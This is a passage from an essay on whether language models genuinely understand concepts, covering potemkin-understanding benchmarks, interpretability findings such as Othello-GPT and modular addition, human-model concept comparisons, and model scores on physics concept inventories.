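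Game theory shows the opposite pattern. Models classified games fairly well but constructed a suitable one only 29% of the time. Some of these construction tasks are difficult. One sample task involves a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their actions at random with certain probabilities and no player can do better by changing their own strategy. It asks for a game in which Player 1 chooses action A with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.7, which requires payoffs that make Player 2 indifferent between her own actions. If she gets 7 when both players choose A, 3 when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, then A gives her 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 on average and B gives her 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so she is indifferent. Player 1's payoffs must be chosen in a similar way. Many students who can recite the definition of this equilibrium would presumably get stuck on the task.

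Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 edited examples, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects how well models can alter payoff tables. The literary prompts could include requirements unrelated to the concept being tested, such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". If the graders marked down a perfect haiku for having no dialogue, they were measuring how well a model follows instructions, not whether it understands haiku.

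### How would people have done?

Nobody gave these tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks might be too hard for people too, and rejected that objection after looking at examples of the models' mistakes. They selected the examples in their appendix to illustrate mistakes that people typically would not make.

It is hard to imagine an adult who understood the rules involved making some of these mistakes. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It could also state that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but it could not name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work.

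But a few strange mistakes do not show that most were strange. The potemkin rate counts a failure to rhyme with "out" the same as a failure to construct a difficult equilibrium. Van Duijn and colleagues have since repeated the claim that models fail to apply definitions in ways that no human who can give the definition would, but no human data support that claim for the benchmark as a whole.

A fair comparison would test people who can define the concepts on the same tasks. Suppose these people generated correct examples 75% of the time, compared with the models' 60%. The gap to explain would then be 15 percentage points instead of 40. If people also scored 60%, there would be no gap in accuracy, although the models might still make different kinds of mistakes.

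Testing people would also show whether definitions are keystones. No person who passes a keystone set misunderstands the concept, so one clear counterexample is enough to show that a set is not a keystone. A child who has memorised "five, seven and five syllables" but thinks that a syllable is a word would give the same answers as the word-counting machine. Bengson and Moffett's example of a five-year-old who knows only that three times three is nine is a similar case. Definitions are probably good evidence of understanding in adults, but they are not the proof that the formal argument requires.

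Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too short an exam. We might not believe that a student understands the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. They therefore simulated longer exams, each with a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. Among models that did better than chance, this happened for 19% of concepts after the definition alone and for 40% after the definition and four classifications.

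They call this improvement modest. But requiring ten correct answers in a row is severe, as it is with the ten-grid puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. If the answers are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time will pass about 20% of the time, and one that is right 91% of the time will pass about 39%. By that measure, the models that passed the longer exam were quite reliable. This suggests that an exam with more examples would be a considerably better test for machines than one that relied on definitions, though still far from a guarantee.

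### Checking a model against its own answers

GPT-4o appeared to treat the rhyming poem as a valid example when it completed it with "soft", but when asked afterwards, it seemed to recognise that "soft" does not rhyme with "out". This creates a difficulty for the framework because GPT-4o does not seem to have had a single interpretation, unlike the word-counting machine, which consistently applies a mistaken one.

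To find out which of these was more common, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they prompted each model to classify its own example as an instance of the concept or not. The overall "incoherence" score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so a model's classification conflicted with its original label about 11% of the time.

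Most of this comes from two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each disagreed with nearly a third of their own examples. The other seven averaged about 5%. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with only 2% of its own examples but misclassified about 24% of the benchmark's. Part of the difference may be that models write examples that are easy for them to classify. Still, these figures do not fit well with the claim that models' mistakes in general come from deep incoherence. Coherence does not prove understanding either, because the word-counter's answers would always be consistent with each other.

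Another test does not require human graders. Mancoridis and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. Because a model could score well by marking every answer correct, it also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error and grade that. The resulting potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade.

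They describe 0.62 as a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. But if it gives a wrong answer and then approves it, the test does not count the mistake, so the true number may be higher.

The argument establishes a minimum number of mistakes, but not of misunderstandings. In the paper's own example, Claude correctly answers a question about second cousins. It then invents a harder question, in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answers that the two people are third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents, but then marks its own answer wrong. That is a mistake, but many people who know what a second cousin is would need to work it out on paper to avoid making the same one.

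In the versions with deliberate errors, a model might fail to introduce a real error and then correctly approve the answer. The test counts this as a failure, although the model may only be bad at making errors on purpose.

The two self-checking tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least coherent models but had the best (lowest) score on the automated test, 0.36. The most coherent model, o3-mini, scored 0.66, which is worse than average. If both tests measured how well models grasp concepts, one would expect them to agree more.

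### Explaining a concept and applying it

Even if the benchmark exaggerates the problem, we have good reason to expect definitions to be weaker evidence of understanding in machines than in people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that asking someone to explain a principle, deal with a hypothetical change or try a hard case is a quick way to judge their competence without any record of their past work. An employer who hears a candidate explain double-entry bookkeeping clearly does not usually make her keep a set of books before hiring her.

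This shortcut works only if the ability to explain and the ability to apply usually occur together. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that they do in people, but that language models often have one without the other. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury delivers one verdict. Likewise, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a model's answers. If so, the mechanisms that produce a good definition of ABAB need not be the ones that choose the next word of a poem.

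The model's correct definition may still reflect real knowledge. Queloz and Beckmann think that a model may contain a sound procedure that other mechanisms outweigh, so it can answer badly despite real competence, just as it can answer well by using a shortcut. If that happened with the poem, "potemkin" is a misleading name, because the model had the knowledge and failed to use it.

Research on theory of mind, which is understanding what others believe and want, has found similar problems with human tests. A classic test asks where a person will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) reports that models did as well as people on such a test but did poorly after small changes to the wording. A child who passes usually does not need to be retested with different wording.

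People, too, can sometimes define a concept without being able to apply it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites work by the psychologist Ian Apperly on people with certain clinical conditions who can correctly identify what another person believes but fail to use that knowledge when predicting what that person will do. Such cases are unusual enough that teachers and employers can mostly ignore them.

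An exam that asks only for definitions can underrate what a model understands. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models saw examples that followed a hidden rule about a few of each item's seven or eight attributes. They predicted new cases substantially better than their stated rules would have allowed, and those rules tended to include nearly every attribute instead of only the ones that mattered. Such an exam would also underrate most native English speakers' grasp of grammar, since they put adjectives in the right order without being able to say what the order is.

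### Do newer models still fail?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2025 benchmark on models released in 2026. The 2025 results cover models that developers have since replaced, so they are poor evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

The closest recent test, reported in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), covers only definitions. Models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had to spot definitions that researchers had falsified. Every model missed 69 of them, and 62 of those had been falsified structurally, such as by removing a necessary part. For instance, the original definition of "conversational" refers to an interaction between a user and a system that resembles human dialogue. The falsified version leaves out the user and the system, so it would also cover two machines talking to each other.

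This is weak evidence that newer models have potemkin understanding. The researchers say that people would find omissions like this hard to notice. In another case, Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition from computer memory management, although its reasoning included the missing condition, that pages load only when something refers to them. It seems to have known the correct definition and supplied the missing condition without noticing that the text omitted it. The test also did not ask models to apply the terms, so it cannot show whether they would define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

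A rerun would be fairly easy because Mancoridis and colleagues published their data, but it would need new questions. They chose competition poems that appeared after each model's training data ended, but their examples have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have learned the answers.

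## Must a machine grasp a concept in the way people do?

The machine that counted words instead of syllables failed at HAIKU because its method gave wrong answers. A machine that looked up every word in a pronouncing dictionary and added up the syllables would probably judge poems at least as well as most people do, though few people judge them that way. Someone who cares only about results will say that this second machine can tell what a haiku is, but someone who wants human-like understanding may not be satisfied.

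Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding from human-like understanding, and thinks that confusing the two leads people either to treat models as minds or to dismiss them as parrots. A standard between the two could require a general method inside the machine instead of a store of answers, but allow the method to be one that no person uses. EQUATION would meet this standard, but LOOK-UP would not.

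### What researchers have found inside models

Beckmann and Queloz, who compared a language model to a jury in another paper, defend something close to the middle standard in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

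The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, means connecting different appearances of the same thing. A model may come across the Golden Gate Bridge by name, in a photograph, or as "the colored bridge in SF". Researchers at Anthropic found a feature, or pattern of activity, in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) that responds to all three, and to text in several languages. It is most active only for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it is not simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

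A feature could be active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up without affecting what the model writes. To test whether this one did, the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences the model's answers, although researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the feature, identify a model's real features.

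The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also involve tracking a situation as it changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on written records of Othello games, without giving it a board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many discs to the other colour, so a list of past moves does not directly show whose disc is on a square now. The model nearly always produced legal moves, even in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

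Researchers then trained simple programs, called linear probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. The probes did badly when trained to look for black and white discs, but were almost perfect when trained to look for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. When researchers changed this internal record of the board, the model made moves that were legal only on the changed board. If they had looked only for black and white, the most obvious description to a person, they might have missed how neatly the model tracked the game. But Othello is a small, closed world, and the model seemed to rely less on its record near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

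### Adding numbers on a circle

At the highest tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, a system grasps a rule that connects many facts. Their example is a tiny network that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12:

55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13

At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%.

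Researchers found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps making a full turn. On this scale 55 is about 175.2° and 71 is about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13.

The network gives each possible answer a score that depends on the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores well on all of them. On a circle that turned 40 times as fast, for instance, 14 would score about −0.61.

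Hardly anyone adds like this, but it would be strange to say that the network had merely memorised its sums, since it has one procedure that works for new cases as well as old ones. However, the researchers trained it only on this kind of addition, whereas a commercial language model has to do thousands of other things with the same weights. They also had to penalise large weights to get the network to drop the memorised answers.

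### Several methods at once

Commercial models often use several methods for the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 and others that compute its last digit, 5, or its last two digits, 95. Together they give 95. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make several sports more likely answers, while the name makes basketball more likely and suppresses the rest.

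In these examples the mechanisms help each other, but they can also conflict. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. Psychologists have long known that people have the same weakness, so a mixture of good and bad methods does not by itself show that a system lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many things, whereas models show little sign of central control.

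This evidence shows that models can contain the right kind of mechanism, but not how often that mechanism produces the answer. A hospital cannot inspect its chatbot's internal workings every time a patient describes a rash. Researchers can partly separate memorization from reasoning, though. When they removed parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, it became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning remained mostly intact.

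### Robins, penguins and compression

None of this shows that a model organises its concepts as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for such a resemblance using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical items are of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

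The team took embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 models. They grouped the words by how close their embeddings were and compared the groups with people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at the layer that matched best. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

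The models matched people's judgments of typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. BERT's correlation was 0.38. Most models of the kind behind today's chatbots had correlations below 0.15 with embeddings from the input layer.

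They also measured how efficiently people and models group things, using a score L that is better when it is lower:

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. Eight animals in a single group have a complexity of 0 bits, because knowing the group doesn't narrow down the animal. Splitting them into two groups of four gives 1 bit, and putting each animal in its own group gives 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between each item's embedding and the centre of its group. Larger groups reduce complexity but usually increase distortion.

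The models' groups always had lower, and therefore better, scores than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. This conclusion seems too strong. The models' groups were produced by k-means clustering, which is designed to keep embeddings close to the centre of their group. People's categories were not chosen for this, so they were likely to score worse even if people and models thought about birds in the same way.

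The weak match on typicality is harder to dismiss, but the study measured it from the models' embeddings rather than their answers. A model whose embedding for "robin" is no closer to "bird" than its embedding for "penguin" might still answer that robins are more typical birds. The study also had to leave out models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their developers do not release embeddings.

### Choosing the odd one out

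*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and two models chose which of three objects was least like the other two. The objects came from a set of 1,854, and the study used about 4.7 million judgments from people and the same number from each model. People and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read the objects' names and descriptions.

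The team then looked for a small set of properties that could explain each model's choices, and settled on 66 to match the number earlier researchers had found for people. Most were easy to label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". By a loose criterion (a correlation above 0.2), people and both models shared 38 properties. By a stricter one (above 0.4), 31 of GPT-3.5's properties and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

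People relied more on colour and shape than the models did, with separate properties for red, white and tubular things. The models tended to divide categories more finely. GPT-3.5, for example, distinguished livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. The task may explain some of the difference in the use of colour, since a written definition of an object often doesn't include its colour.

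Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are fundamentally similar to people's, though not identical. They also find that patterns in the models' choices correspond to activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly reports that representations learned from text alone predict people's judgments and align with brain activity.

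These conclusions seem to conflict with those of Shani and colleagues, who describe fundamental differences. But the two main studies measured different things.

| | Shani and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Judged how typical items are of a category | Chose the odd one out of three objects |
| What the team took from the models | Embeddings | Mainly choices |
| Models | More than 40 with available embeddings | Mainly GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 |
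| Where models were most like people | Boundaries between categories | Broad kinds, such as animals and food |
| Where they were least like people | Typicality within a category | Colour and shape |

Du and colleagues also compared choices with embeddings, using 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures, similarities based on its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, while those based on its embeddings correlated at 0.42. A study that looks only at embeddings can therefore make a model seem less human-like than its behaviour suggests. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49, so the method made almost no difference.

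The choice of question probably matters too. Most people would find it harder to rank twenty birds by how typical they are than to say whether a robin is more like a penguin or a hammer. A model could do well on the comparison and badly on the ranking, so both studies may be right about what they measured. Neither tested the leading models of 2026.

### Nested sentences and fair comparisons

A comparison with people can also go wrong before anyone looks inside the model. Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining psychological terms by the human case while also idealising people. Someone who denies that a machine understands addition because it sometimes fails to carry a digit is probably making this mistake, since people sometimes fail to carry digits too.

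Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, add two biases. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a system that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. A model can fail for reasons unrelated to that ability, just as a nervous student may fail an exam although she knows the material.

In "the dogs that the man who feeds the cat owns are hungry", which has one clause nested inside another, the verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", although "man" and "cat" come in between. In 2022, a team led by Yair Lakretz found that people were better than language models at difficult sentences of this kind. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples.

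When the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. They also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. The earlier gap therefore seems to have reflected how much help people and models each got with the task, and it was not good evidence that models cannot handle nested grammar.

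The examples may have taught the models something they did not already know, but the training people received may have done the same for them. Researchers could also make the comparison fair by giving neither side any help. They cannot train only one side and then treat the difference in results as a difference in understanding.

Other irrelevant obstacles are easier to miss. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than checking which one it assigns a higher probability, because the question also tests whether it can make explicit judgments about grammar. Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who bought larger jars because the ____ were too big. With only a few processing steps it ranked "jars" higher, but with more steps it correctly ranked "glow sticks" higher. In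 the addition network, memorised answers were still interfering with the general method after it had formed.

A model's defenders may explain away every failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles in which models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse with a shuffled one. One side took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while the other blamed the models' poor counting. The second explanation is worth taking seriously if the failure goes away when researchers help only with the counting. Even then, the system would be inadequate for someone who needs it to solve such puzzles without help.

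### Is a strange method a worse method?

The other bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it does not solve a problem as people do. They argue that competence depends on whether the model's method is general, so an unfamiliar procedure for addition would count if it worked for new numbers.

One objection is that models can't be compared with anything but people, because people are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they think these should guide the search without becoming requirements. Someone who studies flight might similarly start with birds and still accept that aeroplanes fly.

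This seems right about addition but less clearly right about everyday concepts, because people have no proof or formula they can use to check that an unfamiliar method will keep working for those.

### Predicting what a system will do next

The best reason to want human-like organisation is that it would make a system predictable. People can judge a colleague by how she handles a few difficult cases partly because they know how minds like hers usually work. They may learn much less from the same cases about a machine that works differently.

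Models can fail theory of mind tests after small changes to the tests. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" but has not looked inside. GPT-3.5 could say that the person would expect chocolate. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn.

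Other researchers later found that many of these mistakes came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. Models did much better when the puzzle stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. This is a good defence of their grasp of BELIEF, but it also supports the worry about prediction, because nobody would think to explain that fact about bags to an adult taking the test.

Even so, a system doesn't have to resemble people for its behavior to be predictable. Researchers know the method used by the network that adds numbers on a circle, so they can explain why it gets new sums right, out of 12,769 possible ones. A network that learned addition the way people do might well be less reliable. For most concepts, though, nobody has a comparable explanation of how a large model works. Testers then have to try many more kinds of cases than they would for a person, including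 changes that would seem too trivial to matter.

For some concepts, a system has to think somewhat as people do to get good results. Suppose a publisher asks for a picture of a bird for a children's alphabet book. A system that knows only which animals count as birds might choose a penguin, but most people would want something more like a robin. To choose well, the system has to judge typicality roughly as people do, whether or not its embeddings resemble their mental representations.

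## Does the standard rise for more complex concepts?

Nearly any adult could choose a suitable bird for an alphabet book, but far fewer could say what makes two people second cousins or why a satellite stays in orbit with its engines off. If a machine has to know what we can expect people to know, the standard is unclear for concepts people know very little about. One answer is that harder concepts take more to understand, so a machine should have to show more. The other is that it should only have to match laypeople, because experts know the rest.

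"Complex" can mean at least four things here, and the two answers do not fare equally well on all of them.

| What makes the concept complex | Example | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Many conditions | SECOND COUSIN | The nearest ancestors two people share must be great-grandparents of both |
| Dependence on a theory | INERTIA | It makes little sense without FORCE, MASS and ACCELERATION |
| Abstractness | JUSTICE | Just acts do not look or sound alike |
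| Built-in evaluation | CRUELTY | To call an act cruel is normally to condemn it |

A concept can be complex in more than one of these ways. JUSTICE, for example, is evaluative as well as abstract.

### Thirty-two bicycles

A concept with many conditions can be hard to learn even if each condition is easy. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) taught people made-up concepts built from simple features. He found that the difficulty of learning a concept tracked the length of its shortest rule, measured by counting each appearance of a feature in the rule. For example, if every object is either large or small, and either red or blue, "large and red" has length two. "Large and red, or small and blue" has length four and is harder to learn, although it uses the same two features. Length doesn't fully explain how people learn concepts, though. *Complexity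 Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) lists later studies that include evidence that people sometimes use longer rules than they need.

More conditions also make a concept harder to test. Suppose a town considers a bicycle roadworthy only if it has a front brake, a rear brake, a front light, a rear light and a bell. Each item can be present or missing, so there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of bicycle. A rule for ROADWORTHY says yes or no to each kind, which makes 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. An examiner who asks about six kinds of bicycle settles six of the 32 answers and leaves 26 open:

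2³²⁻⁶ = 2²⁶ = 67,108,864

A learner who answers all six questions correctly could therefore be following any of 67 million rules, only one of which is correct. Even 31 correct answers would leave two possible rules.

As with the haiku exam, six questions can be enough if nobody would follow most of these rules. An examiner might assume, for example, that nobody thinks removing equipment can make an unfit bicycle fit. Only 7,581 of the 4.3 billion rules satisfy that assumption. She then asks about a bicycle with all five items and about the five bicycles that each lack one. A learner who accepts the complete bicycle and rejects the other five must also reject every bicycle that lacks two or more items, so only one rule matches the learner's answers.

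The assumption may be false for a machine. A system might have learned from photographs in which bare racing bicycles are often captioned "perfect condition". It could answer all six questions correctly and still accept a bicycle with no brakes, lights or bell, which would be a potemkin.

We might instead assume that a machine prefers simple rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. If we knew that the machine's rule took at most ten bits, there would be at most 1,024 candidates, and six questions that each eliminated half of those remaining would leave at most 16. There is some evidence that language models favour short rules. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave several models labelled examples of made-up numerical concepts and found that they did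 better on concepts with shorter rules, as people do.

But a rule's length depends on the language we write it in. "Count the words" is about as short as "count the syllables", so a preference for short rules would not have kept the machine from misjudging haiku, and an examiner still has to know which mistakes are likely.

For concepts like ROADWORTHY, more conditions require a longer test but not a higher threshold. If the town required ten items, there would be 1,024 kinds of bicycle, but 11 questions would be enough under the same assumption, which needs checking when the learner is a machine.

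### Do people understand zips?

People understand many things less well than they think. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks, and then to write out step by step how some of them worked. When the participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, recipes and the plots of films.

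A standard based on what people say they understand can be too high. Most adults would say they understand zips, and a designer who believed them might require a machine to explain how the slider forces the teeth together, which many of those adults couldn't do. As Chen and colleagues note, the sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to actual understanding, so researchers have to give people the test instead of asking how well they would do.

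A person can fasten a coat without being able to explain a zip, and it would be harsh to say that she doesn't understand what a zip is. INERTIA is different because it gets its meaning from a theory. Someone who believes that a moving object needs a constant push to keep moving has denied the main idea of inertia, as well as failing to explain it.

Theories of understanding also explain what it means for some people to understand more deeply than others. In an example Chen and colleagues take from work inspired by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model of the planets that contains Newton's laws is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means succeeding at a wider range of tasks. On either account, a physics teacher can ask for deeper understanding without simply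 asking for more facts.

### A test of force and motion

Physics teachers' standard test of this kind of understanding is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a set of 30 multiple-choice questions about forces and motion that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. According to *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025), the FCI is purely conceptual, requires no mathematics and quickly became a gold standard for measuring what students understand.

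In one FCI question, a ball on a string is moving in a horizontal circle when the string breaks, and students have to choose its path as seen from above. The ball flies off in a straight line along the tangent, but someone with the wrong idea of inertia may choose a path that keeps curving. The wrong options reflect beliefs that are common among students. The test therefore depends on the kind of assumption that the bicycle examiner made, though here researchers had studied students' mistakes first.

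Students find the questions hard even after taking a course. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, cite average scores of 56% and 66% among undergraduates who had done so. They note that teachers mainly use such tests to compare teaching methods by how much a class improves, not to certify that any one student understands.

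Several teams have given the FCI to language models. Babayeva, Dunlap and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, supplied the questions as text with separate pictures. Reid and Galloway, in *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, repeated Kortemeyer and colleagues' test with a newer model. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave the model screenshots of 20 questions and let it answer only with a letter.

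Models may have seen the FCI in training, because it has circulated for decades. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 21 questions about relative motion that had never appeared online. The researchers asked each model every question 30 times and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students.

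| Who took the test | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FCI | 69% | Reid and Galloway |
| GPT-4o | FCI, as text with pictures | 77% | Babayeva and colleagues |
| o1 | FCI, as text with pictures | 84% | Babayeva and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 FCI questions, letter only | 76% | Deutsch and Oca |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | FCI | 86% | Reid and Galloway |
| Gemini 3 Flash | New questions | 97% | Tufino and colleagues |
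| Gemini 3 Pro | New questions | 89% | Tufino and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | New questions | 73% | Tufino and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | New questions | 85–86% | Tufino and colleagues |
| Students | New questions | 62% | Tufino and colleagues |

The models' scores on the new questions suggest that they have not simply memorised the FCI. The underlying physics is standard textbook material, though, so these results show that models can apply familiar ideas to new situations but not that they could work out those ideas themselves.

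### Wrong arrows

Most of the remaining mistakes seem to come from the pictures. Babayeva and colleagues sorted the FCI into 19 questions that can be answered without a picture and 11 that require one. In English, GPT-4o and o1 got all 19 right every time. On the other 11, their published results work out to about 38% for GPT-4o and 56% for o1.

In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) gave 17 configurations of OpenAI models an altered version of the question about the ball. The models consistently wrote that the ball would leave along a tangent, but many then chose an arrow that was not a tangent, usually without expressing much doubt. A student who did this would have the concept INERTIA right but be bad at reading diagrams.

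In one of the new questions, a drone flies straight across a river as a boat passes along it, and the question is whether the drone's speed is greater for a passenger on the boat than for someone sitting on a bridge. It is, because the passenger also sees the drone slip backwards. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the passenger sees a speed of √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. About 84% of students got this right. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, got it wrong all 30 times because it read the picture as showing the drone flying partly along the river. Tufino and colleagues judged that its physics was correct for the picture it described.

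Wording can also lower a model's score. Another of the new questions originally used the word "comoving", a translation from Italian that has a special meaning in relativity theory. GPT-5.2 answered it correctly 3% of the time. After the team replaced the word with "attached", it answered correctly 80% of the time.

These failures should not count against a model's grasp of INERTIA, but they are a reason not to use the model to tutor students whose homework is full of diagrams. They also make the average score hard to interpret. Deutsch and Oca found that GPT-5.1 answered 11 of their 20 questions correctly in all 100 attempts and three in none. Tufino and colleagues found that when models answer incorrectly, they tend to choose the same wrong option repeatedly, often one that few students choose. A model and a student who both score 75% may therefore need help with different things.

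Physics tests at this level no longer distinguish the best models on questions without pictures. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports scores of about 98% to 100% for ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on some of its question sets. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that even leading research benchmarks are nearly saturated. If the standard for INERTIA is the average student who has taken a physics course, current models comfortably meet it on text-only questions.

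### Agreeing about justice

A different problem with abstract concepts is that people agree less about them. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, treat abstractness as a continuum, on which DEMOCRACY is more abstract than PAIN. The less a concept reflects the details of the experiences it came from, the more abstract it is.

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, measured how much 20 adults differed in what they meant by 90 words. They compared people's judgments of how the words were related in meaning, and the patterns of brain activity that the words produced. On both measures, people differed more about more abstract words. The sample is small, and judgments about abstract words may also be noisier. But a review by Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), *Consensus Paper*, also describes abstract concepts as more variable across people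 and cultures. People also differ about common nouns, but less.

Low agreement among people limits how closely we can ask a machine to match them. Suppose the judgments of two typical adults correlate at 0.8 for words like "hammer" and at 0.4 for words like "justice". A model that correlates with people at 0.4 on both falls well short of human agreement on words like "hammer". On words like "justice", it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, so it would make no sense to demand 0.8.

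This does not make JUSTICE easy to understand. A correlation of 0.4 could come from a thoughtful but unusual view of justice or from a shallow one. To tell them apart, a tester can check whether the answers fit together. Someone who thinks justice means giving people what they deserve should apply that idea to wages as well as prison sentences, or be able to say why wages are different. So when a concept is more abstract, a tester learns less from whether a system gives the usual answer and needs to ask more about its reasons.

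### What makes an act cruel?

The philosopher Bernard Williams popularised the term "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts like CRUELTY. Someone who applies a thin concept such as WRONG to a prank condemns it but says almost nothing about what it is like. Someone who calls the prank cruel also describes it, roughly as causing suffering on purpose or without caring.

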